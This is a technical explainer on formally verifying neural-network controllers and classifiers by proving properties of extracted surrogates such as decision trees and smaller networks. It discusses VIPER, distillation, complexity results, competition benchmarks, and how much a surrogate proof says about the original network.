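# Verifying a distilled or extracted surrogate in place of the original neural network

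## Why a smaller model is verified in place of a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. Proving this directly for a neural network often takes too much computation, so researchers extract a simpler model, called the surrogate, from the original network and prove that the surrogate meets the requirement. The surrogate may be a decision tree or a much smaller network. Researchers usually make it by distillation, which means training a simpler model to reproduce the original network's outputs.

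The resulting proof is about the surrogate. Whether it also supports any conclusion about the original network depends on how the two are connected, and most of the difficulty lies in that connection.

### The models involved

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2a − b + 1) outputs 5 when a = 3 and b = 2. When a = 1 and b = 4, the sum is −1, so it outputs 0. Every neuron is therefore either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, outputting 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is one linear formula. Different formulas apply to different regions of inputs, and the number of formulas is often enormous.

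A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions about the input ("is the ball left of the paddle?") that ends in a leaf holding the answer. A rule set is a list of if–then statements, such as "if the gap is under 30 metres and shrinking, brake", together with a convention for handling inputs that match several rules or none.

A policy is any model, such as a network, tree or rule set, that chooses an action in each state of an environment. In a toy version of the video game Pong, the state is five numbers (two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position) and the action is left, right or stay. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled network policies for this game and others into decision trees. They chose trees because a tree can grow to represent complicated behaviour, yet its structure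 is easy to verify, since a checker can take the leaves one at a time. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly.

### What a proof adds to a test

A verification problem consists of a model, a domain (the declared set of inputs) and a property (a precise statement that the outputs must satisfy). The goal is to determine whether any input in the domain violates the property. In the standard case, a model g is safe on a box of inputs X if g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X, where τ is the allowed maximum (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*).

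A single violating input, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the model is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the model. Showing that the model is safe requires proving that no input in X is a violation. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so tests cannot cover them all. A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, though it may fail to prove some things that are true.

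SobolBox, an entrant in this year's VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, illustrates the difference between testing and proof. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it has seen, and reports "safe" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider than the range found. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), SobolBox answered all 60 questions correctly on one benchmark. On another, with 21 questions about image-generating networks, the organisers marked two of its answers wrong. That is a good record for a testing tool, but a proof is supposed to be more reliable.

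Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs, so a "proved" verdict can be wrong. One benchmark in the competition contains counterexamples placed where standard searches are unlikely to find them. On that benchmark, the organisers penalised eight answers from one established verifier and one from the eventual overall winner.

### Why direct verification is hard

Deciding whether any input in the domain violates a property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem quickly on every instance, and an algorithm that did so for one would give fast algorithms for all of them. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

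The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the problem becomes a linear program, a set of linear constraints that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. If a violation exists, the linear program for at least one on/off pattern will find it. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

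The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard hard puzzle. A 3SAT puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C" and asks for true/false values that satisfy all of them. Sälzer and Lange turn the puzzle into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) equals 1 if the example clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The network adds up these values for all the clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 are ruled out by requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to be zero for each input x, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Under that requirement, the network can output the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

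(Strictly, it is finding a violation that is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the mirror-image problem, which complexity theorists call coNP-complete.)

Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains computationally hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. The ReLUs cause this hardness. Without them, the network is one linear formula and verification is a linear program (*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, 2026). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the case of few input dimensions. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. They proved that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of SAT, checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible worst-case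 method.

Soltanalian proved, again under a standard assumption, that the general case stays hard even when a little random noise is added to the weights. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on unlikely coincidences among the weights, which the noise would destroy. But all of these are worst-case results. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and verification has been easier in practice than the theory suggests.

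### What direct verifiers manage now

The strongest verifiers avoid trying every pattern by computing upper and lower limits on each neuron's value across the whole domain. Many neurons are always on or always off there, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for them. If the limits on the output rule out a violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the domain into smaller pieces or by treating one undecided neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately, and computes new limits for each part.

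The tool α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026 overall. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on six benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Domain of each question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space, 2–6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
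| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, photo classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes around one image | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Pixel changes around one image | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixel changes around one image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Pixel changes around one image | 123 of 200 |

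Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each question about the 138-million-parameter network concerns small variations of a single photograph, while the benchmark that covers every state a controller could be in uses networks tens of thousands of times smaller. Architecture also matters, since the winner failed to settle 77 of the 200 questions about transformers with only two or three layers. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as safe, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out the cases where they could find counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly answered "safe" might go unnoticed. On a deliberately hard set of image classifiers trained to be robust, the winner settled 38 of 60 questions.

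The benchmarks include no language models with billions of parameters. The closest benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, but the verifiers examine only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input.

The case for a surrogate is strongest when the network is large or unusual in design, or when the property has to hold across a wide domain. For small networks, the case is weaker than it used to be. The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle every one of them within a limit of about two minutes per question. Anyone planning to verify a surrogate should probably try verifying the original network directly first.

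### A proof about a million inputs

Suppose a verifier proves that the surrogate gives a safe answer on all 1,000,000 inputs in a domain. Comparing the surrogate with the original network on every input then shows that they give the same answer on 99.99% of them.

On 999,900 inputs the network gives the same answer as the surrogate, and the proof shows that this answer is safe. On the other 100 the network gives a different answer, which the proof doesn't cover. These 100 answers may all be violations, or they may all be harmless, since an input can have more than one safe answer.

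Because the surrogate is safe on every input, the network can be unsafe only on the 100 inputs where the two disagree. The proof and the comparison together therefore limit the network to at most 100 violations, which is useful to know. But the 0.01% disagreement can't be dismissed as random error, because any violations must be among those inputs. If the network controls a car's brakes and the 100 inputs all describe a pedestrian close ahead at night, it may brake wrongly in that situation despite 99.99% agreement with the surrogate.

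With a million inputs, one could list the 100 disagreements and check the network on each, or skip the surrogate and run the network on all million. Real domains are rarely so small. Five measurements with 100 possible values each make 10 billion combinations, so a 0.01% disagreement rate means a million disagreements. Most measurements also vary continuously. In those domains people estimate agreement from a sample, so nobody has a full list of the disagreements.

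### Three questions about any such proof

Three questions decide what a proof about a surrogate is worth, and they recur at every stage of the work.

The 100 disagreements in the example matter for safety only if the network, not the surrogate, makes the decisions. On those inputs, a property verified for the surrogate may not hold for the network.

A proof covers only the inputs in its declared domain. For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses at a toy version of Pong, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays above a stated minimum.

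What connects the proof to the model that will run? The possible answers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

- There is no connection: someone verifies the surrogate, deploys the network, and has proved nothing about the deployed model.
- Sampled agreement is a measurement of how often the two models give the same answer on inputs drawn from some distribution, and it supports a statistical claim about inputs drawn in the same way.
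- A gap bound is a proved limit ε on the difference between the two models' outputs for every input in the domain, so a property that the surrogate satisfies with more than ε to spare holds for the network too.
- Equivalence or over-approximation by construction means that the extraction method itself guarantees a surrogate that either matches the network on every input or allows for everything the network can do.
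- Replacing the network means that the surrogate runs in its place, so the proof is about the deployed model.

The competition includes a small example of a gap bound. The network guides a taxiing aircraft, and the surrogate is a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of the inputs. The verifier has to check whether the network's output stays within a fixed band around the formula. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, and the network stays inside the band in all but one.

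That network had only four inputs. In general, proving a connection between the surrogate and the original network can bring back the difficulty the surrogate was meant to avoid. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying the original network directly.

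## Extracting a surrogate from a trained network

By the mid-1990s, researchers had spent several years trying to turn neural networks into readable rules so that people could understand what a network had learned. They began using the results for verification only later. Some early methods treated each neuron as an on/off switch and listed the combinations of inputs that would turn it on. Craven and Shavlik reported in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that the resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to understand.

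Their own algorithm, TREPAN, ignores the network's insides and builds a decision tree from its answers. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because every question divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN makes up new inputs that belong on a particular branch and runs the network on them, so in their experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. It always extends the branch with the largest value of

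reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree already matches the network. It therefore works first on the branch that accounts for the most disagreement.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks, with a limit of 15 questions per tree. The extracted trees gave the same answer as the network on 86% to 96% of test examples. In one task, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, the network was right 94.1% of the time and the extracted tree 91.4%. A tree trained directly on the data was right 90.3% of the time and used 155 questions. The TREPAN tree used 10, though a TREPAN question can combine several conditions.

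Distillation was developed to reduce the computing resources needed to run large models, not to help verify them. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on work by Caruana and collaborators that compressed a group of models into one. For a classifier, the simpler model usually learns from the original's scores for all classes, which carry more information than the top-scoring class alone. For example, a network that scores a road sign 0.6 for "stop" and 0.4 for "yield" is much closer to changing its answer than one that scores it 0.99 and 0.01.

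### Choosing the form of the surrogate

A decision tree usually tests one measurement at a time, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs. If the right boundary runs diagonally across two measurements, the tree needs many tests to approximate it with a staircase. An oblique tree avoids this by testing weighted sums, such as whether 2a + b is below 5, which gives its regions slanted sides. A rule set takes about as much work to verify as a tree, since each path from the first test to a leaf is one if–then rule. Rules that come from a tree never overlap or leave gaps. Programs and small networks can often express more with fewer parts, but they are generally harder to verify.

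The best form of surrogate depends on the task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing network policies into about 40,000 surrogates, which were linear formulas, trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on classic control problems such as balancing a pole, while trees tended to do best on Atari games. On the Atari games and on simulated robots, the average surrogate performed worse than the original network even with the best extraction method they tried.

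How much reward is lost in distillation depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten network policies into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows five of the ten.

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
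| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the LunarLander network was overfitted and that simplifying it helped. The tree scores 84 points more than the network, so it must act differently in some situations that affect the score. That helps anyone who plans to use the tree, but it makes the tree a less reliable guide to how the network behaves.

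Larger trees can recover some of the lost reward. Bastani and colleagues extracted a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, close to the 4,189 of the original network, which was weaker than Ringer and Tokic's. But each extra leaf gives the verifier another case to check, and trees can grow quickly with depth. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that, with 50 input measurements per agent, a tree 15 questions deep had about 1,800 questions in total and one 20 deep had about 4,200.

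Pruning can bring the size back down. Ringer and Tokic's best method removes the parts of the tree that the policy rarely visits, replays the task, and undoes any cut that loses too much reward. On a version of LunarLander, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the tree's reward fell from 90% of the network's to 78%. The scores varied a lot from run to run, and one intermediate tree with 126 leaves earned only 62%.

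### How VIPER extracts a tree from a policy

A policy is harder to imitate than a classifier because its actions affect which states it reaches next. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the network's own runs and fits a tree to them. Eventually the tree makes a mistake and reaches a state that the network never visited. The tree has no training examples there, so it's likely to make another mistake.

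An earlier imitation algorithm called DAgger fixes this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments on control problems and robots, DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a way of concentrating on the states where mistakes are expensive. It works as follows:

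1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Run the network on each recorded state and label the state with the network's action.
3. Add these examples to a pool that holds the examples from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, picking states more often when a wrong action there could cost more.
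5. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.
6. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

For the Atari game Pong, they used 80 rounds with 10 recorded runs in each.

In step 4, the chance of picking a state s is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and letting the network make every later decision. V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network makes this decision too. The difference is therefore the most that one wrong action in s could lose. Suppose the network expects 200 points in each of two states. In one, the worst action still leads to 198 points, so the weight is 2. In the other, the worst action leads to 20, so the weight is 180, and VIPER draws that state 90 times as often.

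Some training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action but no Q-values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then becomes large when the network gives some action a very low probability, which only roughly indicates how much worse that action would be. Kohler and colleagues didn't apply the weighting to networks of this kind.

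### Why plain imitation fails on critical states

Plain imitation counts every disagreement with the network equally. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which this equal weighting selects the worse of two policies.

A player starts in the middle of a corridor with ten positions on each side. There is a door nine steps to the left, and moving down through it earns 33 points. Reaching the right-hand end earns 32.5 points, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. The network moves the player left and down through the door.

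Suppose the surrogate can only be "always go left" or "always go right". The always-left policy makes 11 decisions and matches the network on 10 of them. Its one mistake is to walk past the door, so it scores 0. The always-right policy matches the network on only 1 of its 11 decisions and scores 32.5. An algorithm that minimises the number of mistakes would choose always-left.

The remedy is to count the reward lost by each action a that the surrogate takes in state s, V(s) − Q(s, a). Always-left then loses 33 points and always-right loses half a point, so always-right ranks higher. VIPER's own weight is cruder because it uses the worst available action in each state, whichever wrong action the tree takes. In this corridor, trying to move down where there is no door ends the game, so the worst action could lose all 33 points at nearly every position, and VIPER's weights would still favour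 always-left.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness with Dpic, an algorithm that takes into account how bad each action would be in each state when building the tree. When a small tree can't reproduce the network's choice, Dpic can favour a harmless alternative over a disastrous one.

### What the performance bounds promise

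Bastani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the weighted method can lose. Let J be the negative of a policy's expected total reward, so that lower is better, and let T be the number of steps. The earlier bound for DAgger is

J(surrogate) ≤ J(network) + u·T·ε + a small term,

where ε is the surrogate's average error rate during training and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. The new bound is

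J(surrogate) ≤ J(network) + T·ε_w + a small term,

where ε_w is the average error after multiplying each error by the weight of its state.

In a 200-step task that gives one point per step, where a single mistake can lose everything, T and u are both 200. With an error rate of 1%, the first bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which is useless because only 200 points are available. If all the errors are in states with a weight of 2, ε_w is 0.02 and the second bound allows a loss of only 4 points. If they are all in states with a weight of 200, the second bound also gives 400, so the improvement depends on the surrogate being accurate in critical states.

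The new bound doesn't formally cover VIPER's trees, because the proof requires a training method with guarantees that no known method for trees provides. VIPER therefore uses the weighting as a heuristic.

Both bounds limit the loss of expected reward, but neither guarantees safety. A surrogate could keep 99.9% of the network's reward and still crash in one run out of a thousand. One of Bastani and colleagues' trees played toy Pong perfectly in tests, but verification then found a starting position from which it could lose.

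More recent evidence comes from trees that researchers trained directly, not to imitate a network. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to prove that CartPole trees with near-maximal reward would keep the pole up and the cart in bounds for 200 steps. They didn't succeed for any of the trees, and for one the proof reached only 27 steps. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the method can fail to prove something true. But high reward was a poor guide to what they could prove, even though the CartPole reward directly measures how long the policy avoids failure.

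### Smaller trees and weaker agreement

In practice, VIPER's weighting helps mainly by producing smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger, which weights all errors equally, on Pong with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | VIPER | Unweighted imitation |
|---|---|---|
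| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's tree gets the same perfect score at about a tenth of the size, and one kind of check ran more than ten times faster on it.

Part of the saving comes from letting the tree disagree with the network where doing so barely lowers the reward. This works well for a tree that will replace the network, but it weakens a tree meant as evidence about the network, because a disagreement that doesn't lower the reward can still violate a safety property that the reward doesn't measure. The always-right policy is an extreme case, since it scores almost as well as the network, but a proof about it would be almost no evidence of what the network does.

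Li and colleagues raise a related concern that VIPER's pooled data includes states the network would never reach, and that fitting the tree to them can make it less consistent with the network. Dpic avoids this by learning only from the network's own runs, and one version also adds a penalty for each disagreement with the network.

In the Pong comparison, the original network takes screen images as input, while the tree takes positions and speeds. A proof about the tree therefore covers different inputs, and connecting it to the network would require a guarantee about the step that extracts those values from the images.

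Later methods have improved on VIPER. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MoËT, which combines several trees, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) deals with policies that have to coordinate, such as the traffic-signal controllers at seven intersections in Ingolstadt, which each get their own tree.

In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) searched for the best tree of a given depth instead of imitating an existing policy. In one of their examples, a robot that sometimes slips has to leave a maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree four questions deep. Another policy takes 13.3 steps and needs a tree only two deep, but an algorithm that faithfully copies the best policy would never find it.

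The tool dtPAYNT considers a large group of policies at once and computes the best one, ignoring the limit on tree depth. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the group. Otherwise, it checks whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent the policy. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. If such a tree exists, it becomes the new best. If not, the tool splits the group and repeats the process on each part.

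On a model with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT cut an existing decision tree from 236 questions to 22 while losing less than 1% of the tree's performance. The method needs a complete model of the environment, with a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. It optimises only performance, so the smaller tree's policy can differ substantially from the larger tree's.

Training a tree directly has also become more practical. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tested a direct method on a pole-balancing task, and it scored only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. König and colleagues cite recent directly trained trees that are competitive with other methods on several benchmarks. A team that only needs a verifiable controller may therefore not need a network. Extraction is still necessary when the network already exists and people want to keep or understand its behaviour.

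### Extracting a program

A program can mix arithmetic with if–then branches, and in richer languages also loops and memory. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual plan as extracting a program, verifying it, and using it as the controller. To extract the program, researchers usually define a small programming language and search it for a program whose actions match the network's. The search is the hard part because even a small language allows an enormous number of programs. Bastani and colleagues noted that the programs from one early method performed worse than networks even at balancing a pole.

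Kohler and colleagues avoid this search. They distil the network into a standard form, such as a linear formula or a tree, and then write that form out as plain Python with every operation visible. For a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the program computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. The program is short enough to check by hand, but it can represent only what the standard form can.

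The language limits what the extracted program can do. *DiPRL* (2026) reports strong policies in a language whose only control structure is if–else, but warns that the method may produce a readable but inferior program when the best strategy needs loops or a way to track time. Adding loops would help with such tasks but make verification harder, because the verifier would have to account for every possible number of repetitions.

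### Networks that are easier to verify

Trees suit policies that choose from a short list of actions. A controller that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, is often easier to imitate with another network. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposed training the new network to be easy to verify as well as accurate. The new network was the same size as the original, but its output changed more gradually as its input changed.

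They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. A small L means that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. In their main experiment, a network steers a simulated car, with −1 and 1 as the extreme steering commands. The original network had an estimated L of 244.3, so as far as this estimate shows, changing the input by 0.01 could swing the steering from one extreme to the other. For a network with L = 13.1, the same change could move the steering by at most 0.131.

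The verifier, ReachNN, replaces the network with a polynomial and must bound the resulting error. It measures the error at a grid of points, then adds an allowance, proportional to L, for the gaps between them. A larger L therefore requires a finer grid. The car's network has three inputs, so cutting L from 244.3 to 13.1 allows a grid about 19 times coarser in each direction for the same allowance, or roughly 6,500 times fewer points.

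Training has two goals. One is to minimise the average squared difference between the outputs of the new network and the original. The other is to minimise (L − L_target)², a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Simply adding the two would require a weight that is hard to choose, so Fan and colleagues compare the directions in which each goal would change the network:

- If the directions are compatible, training moves between them and improves both.
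- If they conflict, training reduces the output difference while trying not to increase L.
- Once the output difference is small enough, the priority switches to reducing L.

The method doesn't need the original training data, because it can run the original network on as many new inputs as it likes.

The goal was to prove that the car would reach a target area within 40 steps without hitting an obstacle. For the original network, ReachNN ran for 13 hours and returned "unknown", because by step 15 its over-approximation of the car's possible positions overlapped an obstacle. It got as far as step 34 with L reduced to 100, and proved the property in 78 minutes with L reduced to 13.1.

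The benefit of a smaller L depends on the verifier. A second tool, Verisig, still returned "unknown" for a similar network with L reduced to 17.1. In a separate test on a simpler system, a third tool, Sherlock, performed about equally well with small and large values of L.

With the smoother network, the car also turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. Fan and colleagues used this network to control the car, so their proof covers the controller that runs but not the original network, which also reached the target safely in simulations.

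The same group later built this distillation into an improved version of the verifier, which Fan, Huang and colleagues present in *ReachNN*. For one control system, the tool returned "unknown" after 12,718 seconds with the original network but proved the property in 103 seconds with the distilled one. Distillation took about four minutes on average. For this system, the group allowed the two networks' outputs to differ by up to 0.4, compared with 0.05 for the car, so the faster proof relied on a looser approximation.

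*Cocktail* (2021) describes a method that mixes several controllers and distils the mixture into one simpler network with a lower Lipschitz constant, which also used less energy in experiments. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) concerns distilling a network whose robustness rests on tests into one whose robustness is meant to be provable.

The other option is to make the network smaller. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), Shriver, Xu and colleagues built a tool that removes or shrinks layers and then retrains the smaller network by distillation. They tried it on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images.

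| Network | Neurons | Average time per property | Mean squared difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 20,000 seconds, ending in "unknown" | – |
| Moderately reduced | 74,045 | 5,000 seconds | 0.008 |
| Heavily reduced | 161 | 30 seconds | 0.062 |

Removing about a tenth of the neurons made verification four times faster. Shriver and colleagues recommend setting limits on error and verification time in advance, then searching for a network that meets both. With limits of 0.01 and three hours, the moderately reduced network qualifies. But its error of 0.008 is an average, so it could still steer very differently from the original network on a particular image. Shriver and colleagues expected developers to deploy the reduced network itself if it passed verification.

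## Proving properties of an extracted decision tree

The verifier of a reduced network still has to deal with neurons that may be on or off, which a decision tree doesn't have. A tree divides the inputs into boxes, one for each leaf, and gives the same answer throughout each box, so a property of infinitely many inputs can be checked with one short test per leaf.

### From a tree to a list of boxes

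*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find the boxes. The process starts at the tree's first question, with a box that contains every possible input. A question such as "is measurement t at most η?" cuts the box in two along that measurement only. The "yes" branch gets the part where t ≤ η, and the "no" branch gets the rest. The box at each leaf contains exactly the inputs that lead there.

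In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, for example, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) distilled a network into a decision tree that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The tree uses the pole's angle θ, in radians, and its angular velocity ω, in radians per second. Negative values mean the pole is leaning or swinging to the left. The tree first checks whether θ ≤ −0.014 and, if not, whether ω ≤ −0.201.

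| Leaf | Angle θ | Angular velocity ω | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most −0.014 | any | left |
| B | above −0.014 | at most −0.201 | left |
| C | above −0.014 | above −0.201 | right |

With u = −1 for left and u = 1 for right, the same tree as a logical constraint is

(θ ≤ −0.014 and u = −1), or
(θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201 and u = −1), or
(θ > −0.014 and ω > −0.201 and u = 1).

Suppose we want to prove that the tree pushes right whenever the angle θ is between 0.05 and 0.2 and the angular velocity ω is between −0.1 and 1. Only leaves A and B could violate this property, because leaf C pushes right. Leaf A applies only when θ is at most −0.014, and leaf B only when ω is at most −0.201, so no state in the given ranges reaches either leaf, and the property holds.

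If we widen the domain so that ω runs from −1 to 1, it overlaps leaf B, and any point in the overlap, such as θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.5, is a counterexample. In that state the pole leans right but is already swinging back to the left, so pushing left may be sensible, and the property could be at fault rather than the tree.

### Distance to a different action

Robustness is a common single-decision property. A policy is ε-robust at a state if it chooses the same action in every state where each measurement differs by at most ε. For a tree, Chen and colleagues compute the limit directly. If a leaf's box allows measurement t to lie between l and r, then the change needed to bring the value x into that range is

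- 0 if x is already inside,
- x − r if x is too high,
- l − x if x is too low.

The distance to the leaf is the largest of these changes, since they must all happen at once. The distance to a different action is the distance to the nearest leaf that assigns another action.

The example tree pushes right at θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.1. To reach leaf A, the angle must drop by 0.034 with no change in the angular velocity. To reach leaf B, the angular velocity must drop by 0.301. The nearest state with a different action is therefore 0.034 away, so measurement errors smaller than that can't change the decision.

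At θ = −0.03 and ω = −0.3, the tree pushes left. Leaf B doesn't matter here because it also pushes left. Reaching leaf C takes a rise of 0.016 in the angle and 0.099 in the angular velocity, so the distance is 0.099. (This measure treats a radian and a radian per second as equally large, so the result depends on the units.)

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and it is exact.

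### Pong, and a dated comparison

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of the 769-node Pong tree that they extracted with VIPER. At each of five randomly chosen states, they solved a small linear program for every leaf with a different action from the one the tree chose at that state. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the robustness distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The much larger tree from unweighted imitation took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

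For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, on a network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Its distances to the nearest state with a different action were also accurate only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

These times are a poor guide for choosing between the two methods today. Network verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, as the ACAS Xu results show. The tree check could also be much faster, because a 769-node tree has 385 leaves, and with seven measurements the direct formula needs only a few thousand subtractions.

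The tree's original network takes screen images, so Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on another network, which they had trained by a different method on positions and speeds. The Reluplex times therefore don't show how long verifying the original network would take.

The lasting advantage of trees over neural networks is their worst-case verification time. Verifying a single tree takes linear time, while *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that splitting a network's inputs until the verifier reaches an answer can still take an exponential number of steps.

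Robustness is also a weak property, because a tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every game. Bastani and colleagues chose robustness mainly because they could check it without a model of how Atari Pong works.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

Whether a pole falls depends on a sequence of decisions, so Bastani and colleagues gave each time step its own copy of the state variables. For each step, one set of constraints describes the tree's choice of action, and another describes how the action changes the state. They added a constraint that the pole tips too far at some step, then used the SMT solver Z3 to check whether all the constraints could hold together. If they can't, no run of that length is unsafe.

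The task was to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, with all four measurements starting between −0.05 and 0.05. The tree tested one condition and had two leaves. Z3 proved the property in 1.5 seconds.

That proof covers only ten of the task's 200 steps. In the version that Schilling and colleagues used, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, ten steps would last a fifth of a second.

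The proof also uses a linear approximation of the pole's equations of motion. The approximation is good when the pole is nearly upright, but the proof does not account for its error, so strictly the result applies only to the simplified equations. Bastani and colleagues suggest replacing the approximation with upper and lower bounds on the true motion. A proof with such bounds would hold for the full equations.

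A ten-step proof gives little assurance about step 200. König and colleagues also ran their 200-step CartPole check on 21 trees extracted with VIPER. The three trees with the highest rewards all passed for ten steps, but none of the 21 passed the full check, and for 20 of them the researchers found actual failing runs. One of the three best trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem. These aren't the trees from 2018, and the property is slightly different.

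### Stability and a change of teacher

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system settles at its target from every starting state in some region around it. For cart-pole, the target is an upright, motionless pole at the centre. The extracted tree scored a perfect 200, but neither it nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, not to come to rest.

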